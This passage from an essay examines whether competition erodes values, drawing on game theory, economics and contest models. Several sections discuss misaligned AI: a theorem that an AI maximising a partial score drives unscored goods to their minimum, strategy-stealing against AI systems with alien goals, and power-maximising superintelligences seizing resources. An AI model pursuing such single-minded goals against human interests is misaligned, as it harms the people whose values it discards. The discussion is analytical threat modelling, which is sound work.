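A value that arose through competition can still be lost when conditions change. Commenting on Armstrong's post, Sotala compared human nature to a polar bear's fur, which would eventually disappear if the Arctic became warm, just as cave fish lost their eyes.

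Hanson accepts that competition will keep changing what our descendants care about, and he doesn't much mind. In his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, he writes that over four billion years competition has "not remotely destroyed all value", because he thinks creatures with brains have, on average, had lives worth living. He expects Alexander to answer that these creatures kept getting what they wanted only because evolution kept changing what they wanted. Hanson wouldn't find it terrible if descendants who communicated by text stopped paying much attention to sound and mostly lost interest in music, while still enjoying other arts. His evidence suggests that competition leaves creatures who want things and often get them, but it is little guide to whether they will want music or love, which was Alexander's worry.

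### Values that do not help anyone win

All of these arguments defend a value by showing that it helps an agent compete. A party keeps some substance because voters want it, a carpenter gets enough sleep because she makes worse chairs when she is tired, and friends help each other because people who act alone lose. Critics answer that an agent who cares only about winning can also balance several ways of doing so.

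In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of Millidge's talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, one commenter argued that someone who helps you only because it benefits them is not a real friend. The commenter thought it makes little difference whether that person recalculates every day or follows a habit, because people drop habits that stop working, just as anyone who puts on high heels soon changes how they walk. Another commenter said it is useful that corporations have reputations and can make agreements, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead. A reply conceded that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, and maintained only that it can and that it did in human evolution.

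*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) makes the worry precise with a theorem. Suppose people care about several attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level, and an AI system maximises a score that depends on only some of them. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest level. If a missing attribute were still above that level, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts. This would increase the score, so the state would not be final.

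An agent that aims only to succeed in a contest will give up whatever doesn't contribute to success, provided it can trade any attribute for any other and keeps trading until it can gain nothing more. Few people or firms come close to that, though future competitors might.

How much of value would be left depends on which good things contribute to success. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, Carlsmith (2025) says that consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and reflect on what it is doing. If so, even power-maximisers would be conscious, but nobody knows whether this is true. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and about beauty, since missiles work well without being very beautiful. He thinks cooperation might help agents compete, but doubts that kindness to the weak would.

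A result in game theory partly answers the critics. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2004) shows that in almost every game, and for almost every way a player's aims can depart from its actual payoff, some degree of that departure benefits the player because of how opponents respond. Selection for higher payoffs will therefore not remove such departures.

For example, suppose two bakeries get their ingredients for free, and a loaf sells for $12 minus $1 for every hundred loaves they bake in total. If both owners care only about profit, each bakes 400 loaves, the price is $4 and each earns $1,600. Now suppose one owner loves feeding people, so that every loaf she bakes is worth $3 to her on top of its price, and her rival knows this. She bakes 600 loaves, and his most profitable response is to cut back to 300. The price falls to $3, and she earns $1,800 while he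 earns $900.

This works only if the owner really does care about something besides profit. An owner who cared only about profit would cut back to 450 loaves once her rival was down to 300, and a rival who foresaw this would not have gone down to 300. Caring about something for its own sake can therefore sometimes win a contest that pure calculation would not, a possibility missing from the critics' argument about friendship. But an owner who loves leisure does worse by the same arithmetic. If each loaf takes up free time that she values at $3, she bakes 200, her rival bakes 500 and her profit drops to $1,000. The effect also requires rivals who know what she cares about and are few enough to respond to her, since in a market with thousands of bakeries nobody would change their plans because of her.

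A value might also survive by being attached to other traits that help in competition. In another Overcoming Bias post, *The past and future of good and evil*, Hanson argues that a civilisation can preserve an unusual trait such as open inquiry for long only by mixing it into "an adaptive cultural package". The trait can then be a disadvantage in itself, as long as the whole package outcompetes its rivals and nobody can easily copy the rest without it.

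The end of slavery may be a case in which people gave up a competitive advantage because they thought the practice was wrong. Alexander considered slavery in the American South inefficient. Nintil disagrees, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel, and adds that people can decide to abolish a practice even if it is profitable. But abolition in the United States took a civil war, and the side that relied on free labour won. Abolition may therefore have cost the planters a great deal without making the country as a whole less competitive.

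According to Mowshowitz, people look at their incentives every day, see where these would lead and say "not today", and so far this has mostly worked. He concedes that it would not stop a superhuman AI, because such an agent might care only about X. It would then have no reason to leave resources for Y, and the harder it pursued X, the less likely Y would be to survive. Nintil dismisses most of Alexander's cases but likewise leaves two unsolved: a society of copied human minds that can multiply at will, and a superintelligence with bad goals.

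## The case that values which can wait survive

An agent that cares about something besides winning can act exactly like one that doesn't until the competition ends. A family that hopes to build a concert hall can run its business as hard as a rival that only wants a bigger business, then build the hall afterward. The hall costs the family almost nothing while they compete, so compound growth gives the rival almost no lead. If this works, the single-minded superhuman agent that worries Mowshowitz has no edge over an equally capable agent with better goals.

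### Copying the strongest strategy

The name of this idea, strategy-stealing, comes from a proof about board games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. They can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy.

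In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to contests for control of the long-run future. Suppose AI systems with goals that people don't share control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. People could copy whatever the systems do to gain money, knowledge or power, and so might hope to keep about 99% of the influence over what happens later. Christiano calls this an assumption because he expects it to fail in several ways, and he spends much of the post looking for them.

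Jessica Taylor had proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. Her players hold interchangeable positions, and their payoffs always add up to one. If three quarters of the players join forces and know how the other quarter will play, they can split into three equal teams that each copy that quarter's strategy. Each of the four groups can then expect a quarter of the total payoff, so the coalition can expect three quarters.

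A minority has no such guarantee. Suppose a hundred players each pick one of a hundred colours, and everyone who picked the most popular colour shares the prize. If fifty-one of them secretly agree on a colour, the other forty-nine each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of guessing it and together can expect less than 1% of the prize. Christiano finds the same limit in ordinary life, where people can gain influence by working mainly with others who share their values. A majority can copy this strategy from a minority, but a minority that tried it would have fewer partners to choose from.

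Taylor's theorem also requires that nobody can destroy the prize. Suppose two companies are digging towards the same ore beneath a town, and whichever digs fast will get it, but with a one-in-four risk of flooding the town. The careful company values getting the ore at 10 points, its rival getting it at 8 and a flood at 0. Digging fast is worth 7.5 points to it on average, so it does better to let the rival have the ore. The rival cares only about the ore, so it digs fast. The careful company could do the same, but it would do worse by its own values.

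### How small the cost could be

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run future, estimated how much a civilisation loses by keeping its other values while it competes. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with people who lead happy lives, and the other only wants to spread. Unlike the lineages that fall behind in Hanson's model, the first civilisation devotes almost no resources to happiness until its probes reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then starts creating happy lives.

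Until then, its probes carry only an instruction. A probe that builds copies of itself at each star needs star charts, a huge technical library and an AI to run it, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman estimated that directions about what to do after settling would add about a billionth to that. Engines, fuel, shielding and factories would weigh far more than the data, so he estimated that the directions would slow the probe by around one part in a trillion. On a journey of ten billion light years, the happy civilisation would end up a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days at close to the speed of light, which could easily matter less than a meteorite strike.

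In an endless universe, even a trillionth would be too much, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. But space is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light years. Like Assadi, Shulman expects error correction to keep later generations of machines from losing their original purpose.

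Shulman accepts that the happy civilisation would also burn stars for speed at first, since a small early gain can bring many more galaxies later. That gain shrinks as the reachable universe fills up, and nobody who wants happy lives has a reason to burn the last stars. Hanson agreed that a patient civilisation could keep a large share this way, but said it would need a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader asked who would bother to program it in, since they wouldn't benefit personally, and whether settled stars would need so much defending that little was left for happiness.

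### What a patient household gives up

Economists have found a similar advantage for patient households. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Frank Ramsey (1928) imagined families that live forever and differ in how heavily they discount the future. A family that discounts future enjoyment at less than the interest rate keeps saving, and its spending rises until more money could not make it happier. A family that discounts at more than the interest rate cuts its spending year after year until it has just enough to stay alive. Society ends up divided into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

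Ramsey only sketched the argument. Robert Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980) proved a version for households that cannot borrow. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. Mitra and Sorger's *On Ramsey's conjecture* (2013) showed that a similar economy approaches this state from any starting point.

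To see what a patient person gives up, suppose Ann and Ben each own half of an orchard that yields 100 baskets of apples a year forever. Ann values each year's enjoyment at 98% of the previous year's, and Ben values it at 95%. For both, each extra basket adds less enjoyment than the last, at a rate that makes it best for Ann to eat 2% of her wealth every year and for Ben to eat 5% of his. They trade apples for shares in the orchard.

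| Years from the start | Ann eats | Ben eats | Ann's share of the orchard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 baskets | 71 baskets | 50% |
| 10 | 35 | 65 | 58% |
| 30 | 50.4 | 49.6 | 72% |
| 50 | 65 | 35 | 83% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 96% |

Ben eats well at first by selling Ann his trees. It takes Ann thirty years to overtake him. By then she has eaten about 337 fewer baskets than if she had eaten half the crop each year, a loss of nearly seven years of her share. If she wanted the apples for parties, she can now throw much bigger ones, but if she wanted to feed hungry neighbours, the people who were hungry in those thirty years got less.

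The orchard is a simple case of a general result. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, gave each trader *i* a survival index,

*s* = log *β* − Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*),

where *β* is the weight the trader puts on next year's enjoyment relative to this year's, *p* is the true probability of each possible event and *q* is the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero for a trader whose beliefs are right and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest eventually consumes almost nothing. Suppose that Ann and Ben also bet each year on a fair coin, and that Ben knows it is fair. If Ann thinks heads has a 60% chance, her index is −0.041 and Ben's is −0.051, so her patience still wins. If she thinks it has a 70% chance, her index falls to −0.107 and Ben ends up with the orchard.

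The index doesn't depend on how much traders enjoy consuming or how they feel about risk. This gives the postponement view some support, because traders with unusual tastes need not be driven out. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, had already shown that among equally patient agents who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately drive out those who don't.

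These results need strong conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning people can trade in advance on every possible event. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that where markets are incomplete, the utility people get from consumption can affect who survives. Kogan, Ross and colleagues showed that markets select for accurate beliefs if either the economy's total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that this result can't be extended much further. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, found that lucky traders with wrong beliefs can do better than skilled ones when there is a continuum of traders, each too small to matter alone. Patience must also persist from one generation to the next. In Andolfatto and Redekop's (1998) model, people die and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient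 people are still richer on average, but they no longer end up with all the wealth.

Patience also depends partly on what someone cares about. A person devoted to people alive today has good reason to spend now, and will lose ground to someone willing to wait. Christiano allows that AI systems that care more about the distant future than people do might get a one-time advantage in shaping it.

Ann could lose to somebody more patient. Suppose there is open land where any apple can become a tree, and a neighbour who only wants a bigger orchard plants every apple he grows. If Ann keeps eating 2% of her wealth a year, her orchard halves relative to his about every 34 years. She could also plant every apple until the land runs out and then start eating. This is Shulman's plan, but if the land never runs out, she never gets to eat.

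### Rivals that good agents cannot copy

Carlsmith thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. His hardest case is an agent that maximises power, and a numerical example shows how much its rivals lose when it refuses a pact.

Suppose two civilisations each own 100 stars and compete for 200 more. Each can burn its own stars as fuel, and they win new ones in proportion to how many they burn. If both want stars to live around, each burns 50, wins 100 and ends up with 150. A pact to burn none and share the new stars equally would leave each with 200, so both have a reason to sign it.

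Now suppose that one side is a power-maximiser, which cares only about how many new stars it reaches. It burns all 100 of its stars. The other side's best reply is to burn about 41, which wins it 59 new stars and leaves it with 117 in total. The power-maximiser refuses the pact because it would cut its winnings from 141 to 100. The other side can't pressure it into signing by threatening to burn everything too, because the power-maximiser would still win 100.

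The other side might be able to bribe the power-maximiser. If it offered 150 of the new stars in return for burning nothing, the power-maximiser would gain 9 stars, and the other side would end up with 150 instead of 117. But the power-maximiser would still have 100 old stars to burn in the next race, so the peace might not last. Carlsmith also has in mind an agent that wants to consume resources for the sake of consuming them, and this kind of bribe would not satisfy such an agent.

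The damage depends on how much burning achieves. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a craft needs about 3.5 times as much energy as at 99%. If we ignore the expansion of space, it finishes a journey of ten billion light years 91 million years sooner. Going to 99.99% more than triples the energy again and saves only another 9 million years. Past some point, extra speed is hardly worth having, though a power-maximiser could spend the energy on more ships or on weapons. Carlsmith points out that it would enjoy an arms race, so unless defending stars takes few resources, its neighbours would have to keep arming too.

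Moral limits can also be a handicap. Besides refusing to lie or steal, a humane agent won't copy a strategy that depends on tyranny or suffering. Carlsmith notes that liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but considers that a small sample of the ways a society could be run. A government responsible for human beings must also keep their air, food and cities safe, which a rival made up only of machines could neglect.

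Agents that care less about the future of their own values save the effort of checking whether their successors will share them. Waiting may also change the people who wait. A family that pursues money to fund a concert hall may come to enjoy money for its own sake, and Carlsmith suspects that competition favours families that do. Hasty agents have a similar advantage. An agent that stops to think may reject a plan that causes great suffering, while a hasty agent that would have been just as horrified goes ahead because it never considered the suffering. It may also be easier to persuade people of some values than of others.

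Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can pick whichever rival would do best against good values, and real competition might never produce that rival. But he thinks the pressure to maximise power could matter long before a pure power-maximiser exists, and some people think capitalism already creates that pressure.

### The dangers of limiting competition

Carlsmith's remedy, a ban on such rivals, would be hard to carry out. Whoever enforced it would have to foresee new kinds of competitor, prevent splits among themselves and keep their own values from drifting, all without halting growth. Carlsmith compares the remedy to the Greek myth in which Cronus eats his children so that none can overthrow him.

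People who favour limits on competition tend to picture their favourite version, but they might get one that is totalitarian, incompetent, or like a guild that keeps newcomers out to protect its members. A civilisation that had limited competition at home would also be weaker if it met alien power-maximisers, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that it would meet nobody. He still believes the best futures need a good deal of control over competition, at least over power-maximisers.

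How much danger is worth accepting depends on how bad the alternative would be. Carlsmith doubts that a world of power-maximisers would be worthless, even setting aside the chance that they would be conscious. They would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and keep learning. Their world might also be more like an ecosystem than an endless heap of paperclips, with many strategies that keep changing as rivals adapt. When an audience member objected that a mindless blight might spread just as well, he replied that intelligence would probably help in dealing with rivals and unexpected problems. He suggests that people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which some find wonderful and others find cruel. That world could still be full of war and suffering, and he thinks the risk is too great to leave competition unlimited.

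### Which values can wait

A value can wait if serving it later is about as good as serving it now. Making new art, seeking knowledge for its own sake and creating new happy lives can all wait. Some things, such as parties, can even be better for the delay. Someone who wanted paperclips could wait just as easily, so whether a value can wait doesn't depend on how good it is.

The value of not harming anyone along the way cannot wait. A country that tortures prisoners to win a war doesn't undo the wrong by treating other people kindly afterwards. Someone who judges actions only by their total results might accept the torture for a larger good, but competition can immediately force someone who thinks torture is wrong whatever the results to give up that value. Carlsmith remarks that strategy-stealing comes from people who think mainly about results, which may be why they find it natural to imagine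 a utilitarian and a paperclip-maker doing all the same things until the end.

Care for particular people can't wait indefinitely either, because they die. The same is true of care for an old forest or a language with few speakers, since either may be gone before the competition ends. Whether leisure can wait depends on how long the agent who wants it will live. A civilisation that expects to last a billion years can postpone it, but a sixty-year-old carpenter can't wait another thirty years.

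Some values can wait only if nobody gets used to living without them. A government can suspend elections during a war and hold them afterwards, but the people who ruled in the meantime may not want to. Privacy may also be hard to restore if officials or companies come to depend on what they learned while it was suspended.

### What would settle the dispute

For the distant future, much depends on whether whoever reaches a star first can defend it with few resources. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance at about 80%, because attackers would have to send far more across space than defenders would need to hold them off, but conceded that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge attacks. If defence is easy and extra speed brings little, a power-maximiser gains little by burning what it owns, and Shulman's low estimate of the loss would be close to right. Engineers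 could also test how reliably machines keep a goal through many rounds of copying, though a test of a few years wouldn't show whether minds that can rethink their goals would keep them for a billion years.

Contests on Earth offer more direct evidence of whether winners return to the values they set aside. Historians can check how often governments restored the freedoms they suspended in wartime, and how often people who put off generosity until they were rich then gave their money away. Such cases are less informative about markets, where a firm that beats one rival soon faces another and may never find it safe to stop competing.

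## What the Prisoner's Dilemma, the dollar auction and contest models predict

In a game with fixed rules and payoffs, we can calculate how much each player gives up. This is hard to do for real contests because nobody knows exactly what the rivals wanted or what else they could have done. Alexander's fourteen cases begin with two such games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the dollar auction. Economists have also built more flexible models, in which rivals choose how much effort to put into winning a prize.

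### Two players with two choices

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is a dominant strategy, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. So both players defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

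Two players who both defect get 1 point each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating, but we can't tell which of their values they lost. The points already cover everything a player cares about, including leisure, fairness and the other player's welfare. A player who hates to cheat gets less than 5 for defecting against a cooperator, and if she gets less than 3, she isn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects may have traded some fairness for money, but the game doesn't imply that she has no fairness left or has stopped caring about it.

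Nintil points out that people cooperate with family and friends because they care what happens to them. Suppose each player values the other's points at a fraction *a* of her own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she cooperates only if *a* is at least two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so she cooperates if *a* is at least a quarter. Nintil argues that if a game between people who care about each other isn't a real Prisoner's Dilemma, then real ones must be rare.

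The Prisoner's Dilemma also has no middle option. Suppose two cafés share a beach, and each looks after half of it. Clearing all the litter from one half brings each café an extra $100 a day and costs the café that does the work $125. If each café must clear all of its half or none of it, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each makes $75 if both clear their halves and nothing if neither does, while a café that clears its half alone loses $25 and its neighbour gains $100. Each café is better off not clearing, whatever the other does, so neither picks up any litter.

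Suppose instead that each café can clear any share *x* of its half, at a cost of 125*x*² dollars, because the last scraps take the most work to find. Its own clearing brings it 100*x* dollars, so it does best to clear 40%, whatever its neighbour does. Each café then makes $60. They would make $80 each if both cleared 80%, so competition halves the clean-up. The all-or-nothing version, with the same cost for a full clean-up, predicted no clean-up at all.

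### When the players meet again

Most dilemmas in social life, Nintil argues, are repeated, and people who expect to meet again have a reason to cooperate. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *δ* of another one, and that both players cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 points a round, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*) on average. A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good if

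3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.5. With an 80% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 15 points and defecting is worth 9. With a 30% chance, cooperating is worth 4.3 and defecting is worth 5.4.

For other payoffs, let *T* be what a lone defector gets, *R* what each player gets if both cooperate and *P* what each gets if both defect. The condition is *δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). On the lake, *T* is $999, *R* is $700 and *P* is zero, so a farmer would keep his filter running if he put the chance of another month at 30% or more. This assumes that once one farmer cheated, all the others would switch off their filters for good.

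With a thousand farms, the pact would probably collapse by accident under such a threat. Suppose each filter has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down in any month, and nobody can tell a breakdown from cheating. The chance that at least one filter fails in the first month is then 63%. Two players who know each other can be more forgiving, because each can see what the other did and answer a single defection with a short punishment.

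Repeated play makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two players who always expect each other to defect have no reason to cooperate. If players know which round is the last, they'll both defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In *Perfect Competition*, a sequel to *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Mowshowitz compares this to people who expect ruthless competition later and so create it now.

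Harder competition can also lower *δ*. A firm with a 60% chance of going bankrupt before it next deals with a partner has at most a 40% chance of another round. With the payoffs above, it would cheat, even if it would have been honest with more slack. (Cooperation can also survive where cooperators mostly deal with each other, as in some population models.)

### Bidding for a dollar

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma can lose only a fixed amount, but in the dollar auction her losses can keep growing. The economist Martin Shubik described the game in 1971, and Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his rules. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing.

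Suppose A has bid 20 cents and B has bid 25. If A quits, he loses 20 cents, but if he bids 30 and wins, he gains 70. B then faces much the same choice, and so on. The bidding can go past a dollar. When B has bid $1 and A has bid 95 cents, A loses 95 cents by quitting but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05.

A bidder can't recover the money he has already bid unless he wins, so at each turn he compares only the cost of the next raise with the chance of getting the dollar. With 5-cent steps, a bidder who is 5 cents behind has to add 10 cents to take the lead, whether the bidding has reached 30 cents or $3. Shubik recommended playing the game at a lively party with a large crowd, and wrote that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars in total.

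*Perfect Competition* classes the dollar auction as "super-perfect" competition, in which players can't break even and can't quit. Bidders can in fact quit, but only by giving up what they have already bid. Mowshowitz's other examples include ride-sharing companies, which paid to enter a market hoping for later profits, then found that too many others had done the same.

### A solution without a fight

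In 1986 the game theorist Barry O'Neill showed that the auction need not escalate if both bidders have limited money and each knows how much the other has. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, by Waniek, Niescieruk and colleagues, sets out his argument, which works backwards from the highest possible bid.

Suppose each bidder has $2.50, bids go up in multiples of 5 cents and a bidder can jump several steps at once. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 can reach it by adding 95 cents, which is worth doing to win the dollar. So once someone has bid $1.55, a rival with a lower bid should quit. Jumping to $2.50 would cost him at least another dollar, so he would gain nothing, and if he raised by less, the first bidder would jump to $2.50 instead.

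By the same reasoning, 60 cents is as strong a bid as $1.55, because it is 95 cents lower. The first bidder therefore offers 60 cents. His rival's next safe bid would be $1.55, so she stays out and he makes 40 cents. If he had opened with 55 cents, she could have bid 60 cents, and he would have quit.

If *b* is each bidder's budget and *s* is the prize, both counted in steps, O'Neill's formula for the opening bid is

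(*b* − 1) mod (*s* − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Here *b* is 50 and *s* is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, and adding 1 gives 12 steps, or 60 cents, as before.

The formula is very sensitive to the bidders' budgets. If both have $1.90, the right opening bid is 95 cents, but if both have $1.95, it is 5 cents. People at a party don't know each other's budgets to the nearest 5 cents. Waniek and colleagues mention two later results in which escalation returns. Wolfgang Leininger found equilibria in which bidders choose at random whether to continue, and Gabrielle Demange found that escalation may be the only stable outcome if bidders are unsure how strong their rivals are.

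Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, analysed two bidders who take turns and know each other's budgets and valuations. If they can raise by only one step at a time and at least one has a limited budget, the richer bidder wins and spends almost nothing, even if the poorer one values the prize far more. The poorer bidder quits at her first turn because she can see that she would eventually run out of money. If both have unlimited money and can raise by several steps at once, the bidder who values the prize more wins, provided the valuations differ by at least one step. The winner gives up little in either case, because the ability to keep bidding is enough to make the rival quit.

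Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, solved the game without budget limits and found a range of equilibria. At one end, someone bids 5 cents and everybody else stays out because they expect a costly bidding war if they join. At the other, the bidders together pay the full value of the prize on average.

In that costly fight, with a $1 prize and 5-cent steps, the trailing bidder raises 90% of the time. A raise costs him 10 cents and gives him a 10% chance that his rival quits and leaves him the dollar, so on average he does equally well by raising or stopping. In the most wasteful equilibrium with two bidders, they pay a combined $1 on average, but more than $1 about 37% of the time and more than $3 between 4% and 5% of the time.

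No equilibrium can bring the auctioneer more than the prize is worth on average, because a bidder who expected to lose money could stay out. Ødegaard and Zheng think the escalation people observe may be a failure to coordinate on one of the many equilibria, so it needn't mean bidders are irrational. They also found equilibria for three bidders in which the lowest keeps trying to leap ahead of the other two until he falls too far behind. In these equilibria, all three expect to profit. Still, if totals of three to five dollars were as common as Shubik wrote, his guests were bidding more than any of these equilibria can explain.

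### How people bid

For *The Dollar Auction Game* (2016), Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra auctioned a prize of 10 units, worth one euro, in a laboratory in Bari. Sixteen people played alone, and another thirty-two played in teams of two. Each person or team faced the same opponent ten times, and the minimum raise was 0.1 units. In the researchers' benchmark equilibrium, one side bids 0.1 units and the other bids nothing.

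Instead, the final bids of two individuals added up to 17.2 units on average, and those of two teams to 12.1. The winning individual bid more than the prize was worth in 26 of the 80 auctions. One pair reached 59 and 60 units in their second auction, so together they owed almost twelve times the value of the prize. They stopped at 0.2 and 0.3 in the fifth, climbed back to 11 and 12 in the eighth, and stopped at 0.1 and 0.2 in the last. In a later version of the study, Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2019) report that bidders clearly learned over the ten rounds, and that individuals did almost as well as teams by the end.

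The experiment had only eight pairs of each kind. The prize was small and only one of the ten auctions counted for payment, so some people may have kept bidding for fun. But people sometimes keep bidding even when the sums are larger. Morone and colleagues describe a class in which the teacher, J. Keith Murnighan, auctioned a $20 bill and the winner paid $54. In the most extreme cases he reported, someone paid $2,000 for $20.

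Some bidders may also want their rival to lose. Waniek and colleagues worked out what happens when a bidder who follows O'Neill's strategy unknowingly faces one who cares only about making him lose money. If each has $2.50, the ordinary bidder opens with 60 cents and expects to win. His rival bids 65 cents. He raises his bid to $1.55, which still looks safe, and she bids $2.50. He loses $1.55, and she pays $2.50 for a dollar. Together they pay $4.05, which is within the range Shubik described, even though only one of them wanted the other to lose money.

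Nintil doubts that traps like the dollar auction last long outside the laboratory. Someone in the room can explain the rules and tell people not to play, and if such auctions were common, a norm against bidding would develop. A bidder could also deter rivals by signing an enforceable contract to beat any bid they make. Conversable Economist adds that two bidders could agree to stop and share the dollar, each threatening to resume bidding if the other cheats.

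These remedies work best among people who can talk to each other and decline to take part. A norm against bidding also gives each person a reason to break it, since a lone bidder can get the dollar for 5 cents. A country with a hostile neighbour can't simply stay out of an arms race.

### Contests for a prize

In the dollar auction, the highest bidder always wins, even if the lead is only 5 cents. Many rivalries depend more on luck. A company that spends twice as much as its rival on lobbying for a contract has a better chance of getting it, but could still lose. Economists model these rivalries as contests in which effort raises the chance of winning. They have applied these models to lawsuits, lobbying and wars, and others have applied similar models to AI developers.

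The standard version, which Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, traces to the economist Gordon Tullock, has *n* rivals competing for a prize worth *V* to each of them. If rival *i* spends *x*ᵢ, its chance of winning is

*x*ᵢ^*r* / Σ *x*ⱼ^*r*,

where the sum covers all the rivals, including *i*. The number *r* measures decisiveness. When *r* = 1, effort works like buying lottery tickets, so a rival who spends twice as much as its only opponent wins two times out of three. When *r* = 2, it wins four times out of five. When *r* = 0, effort has no effect.

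Suppose the others' efforts, each raised to the power *r*, add up to *S*. A rival who spends *x* expects to gain *Vx*^*r*/(*x*^*r* + *S*) − *x*. It should keep spending until another dollar of effort raises its expected winnings by exactly a dollar, which happens when

*V* · *r* · *x*^(*r* − 1) · *S* / (*x*^*r* + *S*)² = 1.

If everyone spends the same amount, then *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*^*r*, and the equation simplifies to

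*x* = *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

Two rivals for a $100 prize in a lottery-style contest each spend $25, so together they spend half the prize's value. This share is called the dissipation. If *n* rivals each spend *x* on a prize worth *V*, the dissipation is *nx*/*V*, which equals *r*(*n* − 1)/*n*, where *r* measures how strongly spending affects the odds of winning.

| Decisiveness *r* | Two rivals | Three rivals | Ten rivals |
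|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 100% | formula fails |

The formula fails when it predicts that the rivals will together spend more than the prize is worth. Each would then expect to lose money and would do better to spend nothing. The formula holds when *r* is at most *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and about 1.11 for ten. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives the same limit. Above it, rivals who all behave alike gain nothing on average.

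When effort is decisive enough, rivals can't all settle on the same fixed amount, so they have to vary their effort unpredictably. Tullock thought they might then together spend more than the prize on average. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) proves that two rivals never do so in equilibrium, however decisive effort is, because each can always choose to spend nothing.

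Rivals can sometimes spend more in total than the prize is worth. If the bigger spender always wins, two rivals each pick an amount at random between zero and the value of the prize, with every amount equally likely. Together they spend exactly the value of the prize on average, but half the time they spend more. Baye, de Vries and Kovenock (1999), in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, found that the share of contests with such overspending falls from 50% with two players to 44% as the number of players grows very large.

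When effort is more decisive, fewer rivals may compete. If rivals can behave differently, some may spend a fixed amount even when *r* is above the limit. With ten potential rivals and *r* = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which two spend a combined 75% of the prize and the other eight stay out, because joining would cost each of them more than it would bring in.

Rivals in a long contest can also keep some of the prize's value. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) covers contests made up of several battles, such as a best-of-five series. Under its assumptions about each battle, expected spending is always less than the prize if the contest can end after a limited number of battles. The upper limit on that spending gets closer to the full prize as the minimum number of battles increases.

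Real people tend to spend more than these models predict. In a 1989 experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, which Baye and colleagues discuss, two players competed for $8. With *r* = 1, the predicted spending was $2 each, but players spent $2.24 on average. With *r* = 3, each spent $3.34, so together they spent 84% of the prize's value. Earlier researchers had expected $6 each because they applied the formula outside the range where it holds.

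Sheremeta reports that people spent on average 72% more than predicted across 30 experiments with lottery-style contests. At that rate, two rivals would together spend 86% of the prize's value instead of the predicted 50%, and four would spend 129% instead of 75%. In one experiment, people also competed for no prize. Those who spent money in that contest spent more than the others when there was a prize, which suggests that they enjoyed winning. Mistakes, impulsiveness and a wish to do better than others may also contribute to overspending.

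The models do better at predicting what makes people spend more or less. Sheremeta explains that in most experiments, people spent more when the prize was larger and less when luck mattered more. Weaker players spent less against stronger ones. Adding players raised total spending, although each person sometimes spent less.

### A budget with other uses

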